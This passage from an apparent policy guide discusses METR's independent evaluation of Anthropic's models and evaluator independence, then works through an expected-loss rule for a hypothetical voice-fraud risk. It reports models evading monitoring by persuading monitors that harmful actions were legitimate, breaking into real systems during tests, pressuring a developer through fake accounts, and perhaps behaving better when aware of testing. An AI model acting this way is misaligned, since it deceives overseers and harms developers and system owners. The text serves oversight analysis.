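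METR could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had tested its models' covert abilities to judge whether they could evade monitoring. The reviewers objected that this missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which later appeared in real incidents. The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume from the public version.

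How much METR could conclude depended on its access. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with little inside information, and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, it had seen extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from such research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

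According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and described what was missing, adding that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check all of METR's reasoning and still have to rely on others' judgment, though they now have METR's as well as Anthropic's.

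Preparing material for outsiders can also reveal what a company has overlooked. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

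Even with good access to a model, evaluators may not be able to tell why it behaves well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 pressured a real developer. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

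### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too weak to check it. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, worth a great deal of money. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a large donor whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof. METR also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end their access.

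Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR depends on Anthropic operationally because it needs permission to study unreleased models. Under terms announced in October, after Gyges wrote, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can still demand cuts in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may tell the public what access it really had.

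When Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In October and November, METR criticised parts of Anthropic's assessment but endorsed its main conclusion. An evaluator afraid of losing access might do that, but so might an honest one if the risk really was low. METR's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its endorsements, because only the criticisms could put its access at risk.

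Money is the easier part to fix. Anthropic says a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay evaluators. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. A law could charge every frontier lab a fee and let a public body choose the evaluators. It could also forbid labs from cutting off evaluators' access after an unwelcome finding, which a pooled fund alone would not prevent.

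### Choose a response that does not depend on trust

The official still has to decide before anyone knows whether Alder's claim is true. Let p be the probability that it is true, H the loss if it is true and nobody acts, R the loss that would remain after a precaution, and C the precaution's cost.

1. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × H.
2. With it, the expected loss is C + p × R.
3. The precaution is worth taking if C + p × R < p × H, which means p > C / (H − R).

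The official should take the precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss it would prevent. The cost should include any damage to competition, such as higher prices if Birch stays out of the market.

Suppose banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, at a cost of $20 million. If Alder is right, this would prevent $150 million of the $200 million loss, so it is worth doing if the probability that Alder is right is above 20/150, or about 13%. Blocking Birch's release as well would cost $120 million and prevent at most the remaining $50 million. That would be a mistake even if Alder were certainly right, so the official can decide against it without knowing whether Alder is honest. The banks' change would also protect customers from misuse of Alder's model and give Alder no advantage over Birch.

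A claimant can exploit the rule by exaggerating the loss. If Alder had claimed a $200 billion loss, almost any precaution would have seemed worthwhile at almost any probability. Evidence of a 14% chance of losing $200 million does not establish a 14% chance of losing $200 billion, so the larger claim needs its own evidence. The rule also treats a loss twice as large as exactly twice as bad, but an official may reasonably act at a lower probability when the damage would be permanent.

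It also shows what the laboratory's test is worth. At 14%, the new bank checks are barely justified, with an expected net benefit of about $1.4 million. If the official waits for the test, there is a 20% chance that the model fools the banks, in which case the checks have an expected net benefit of about $66 million. Otherwise the official drops the checks and saves the $20 million. Waiting therefore raises the expected net benefit to about $13 million, so the test is worth nearly $12 million, provided that the result arrives before Birch releases the model.
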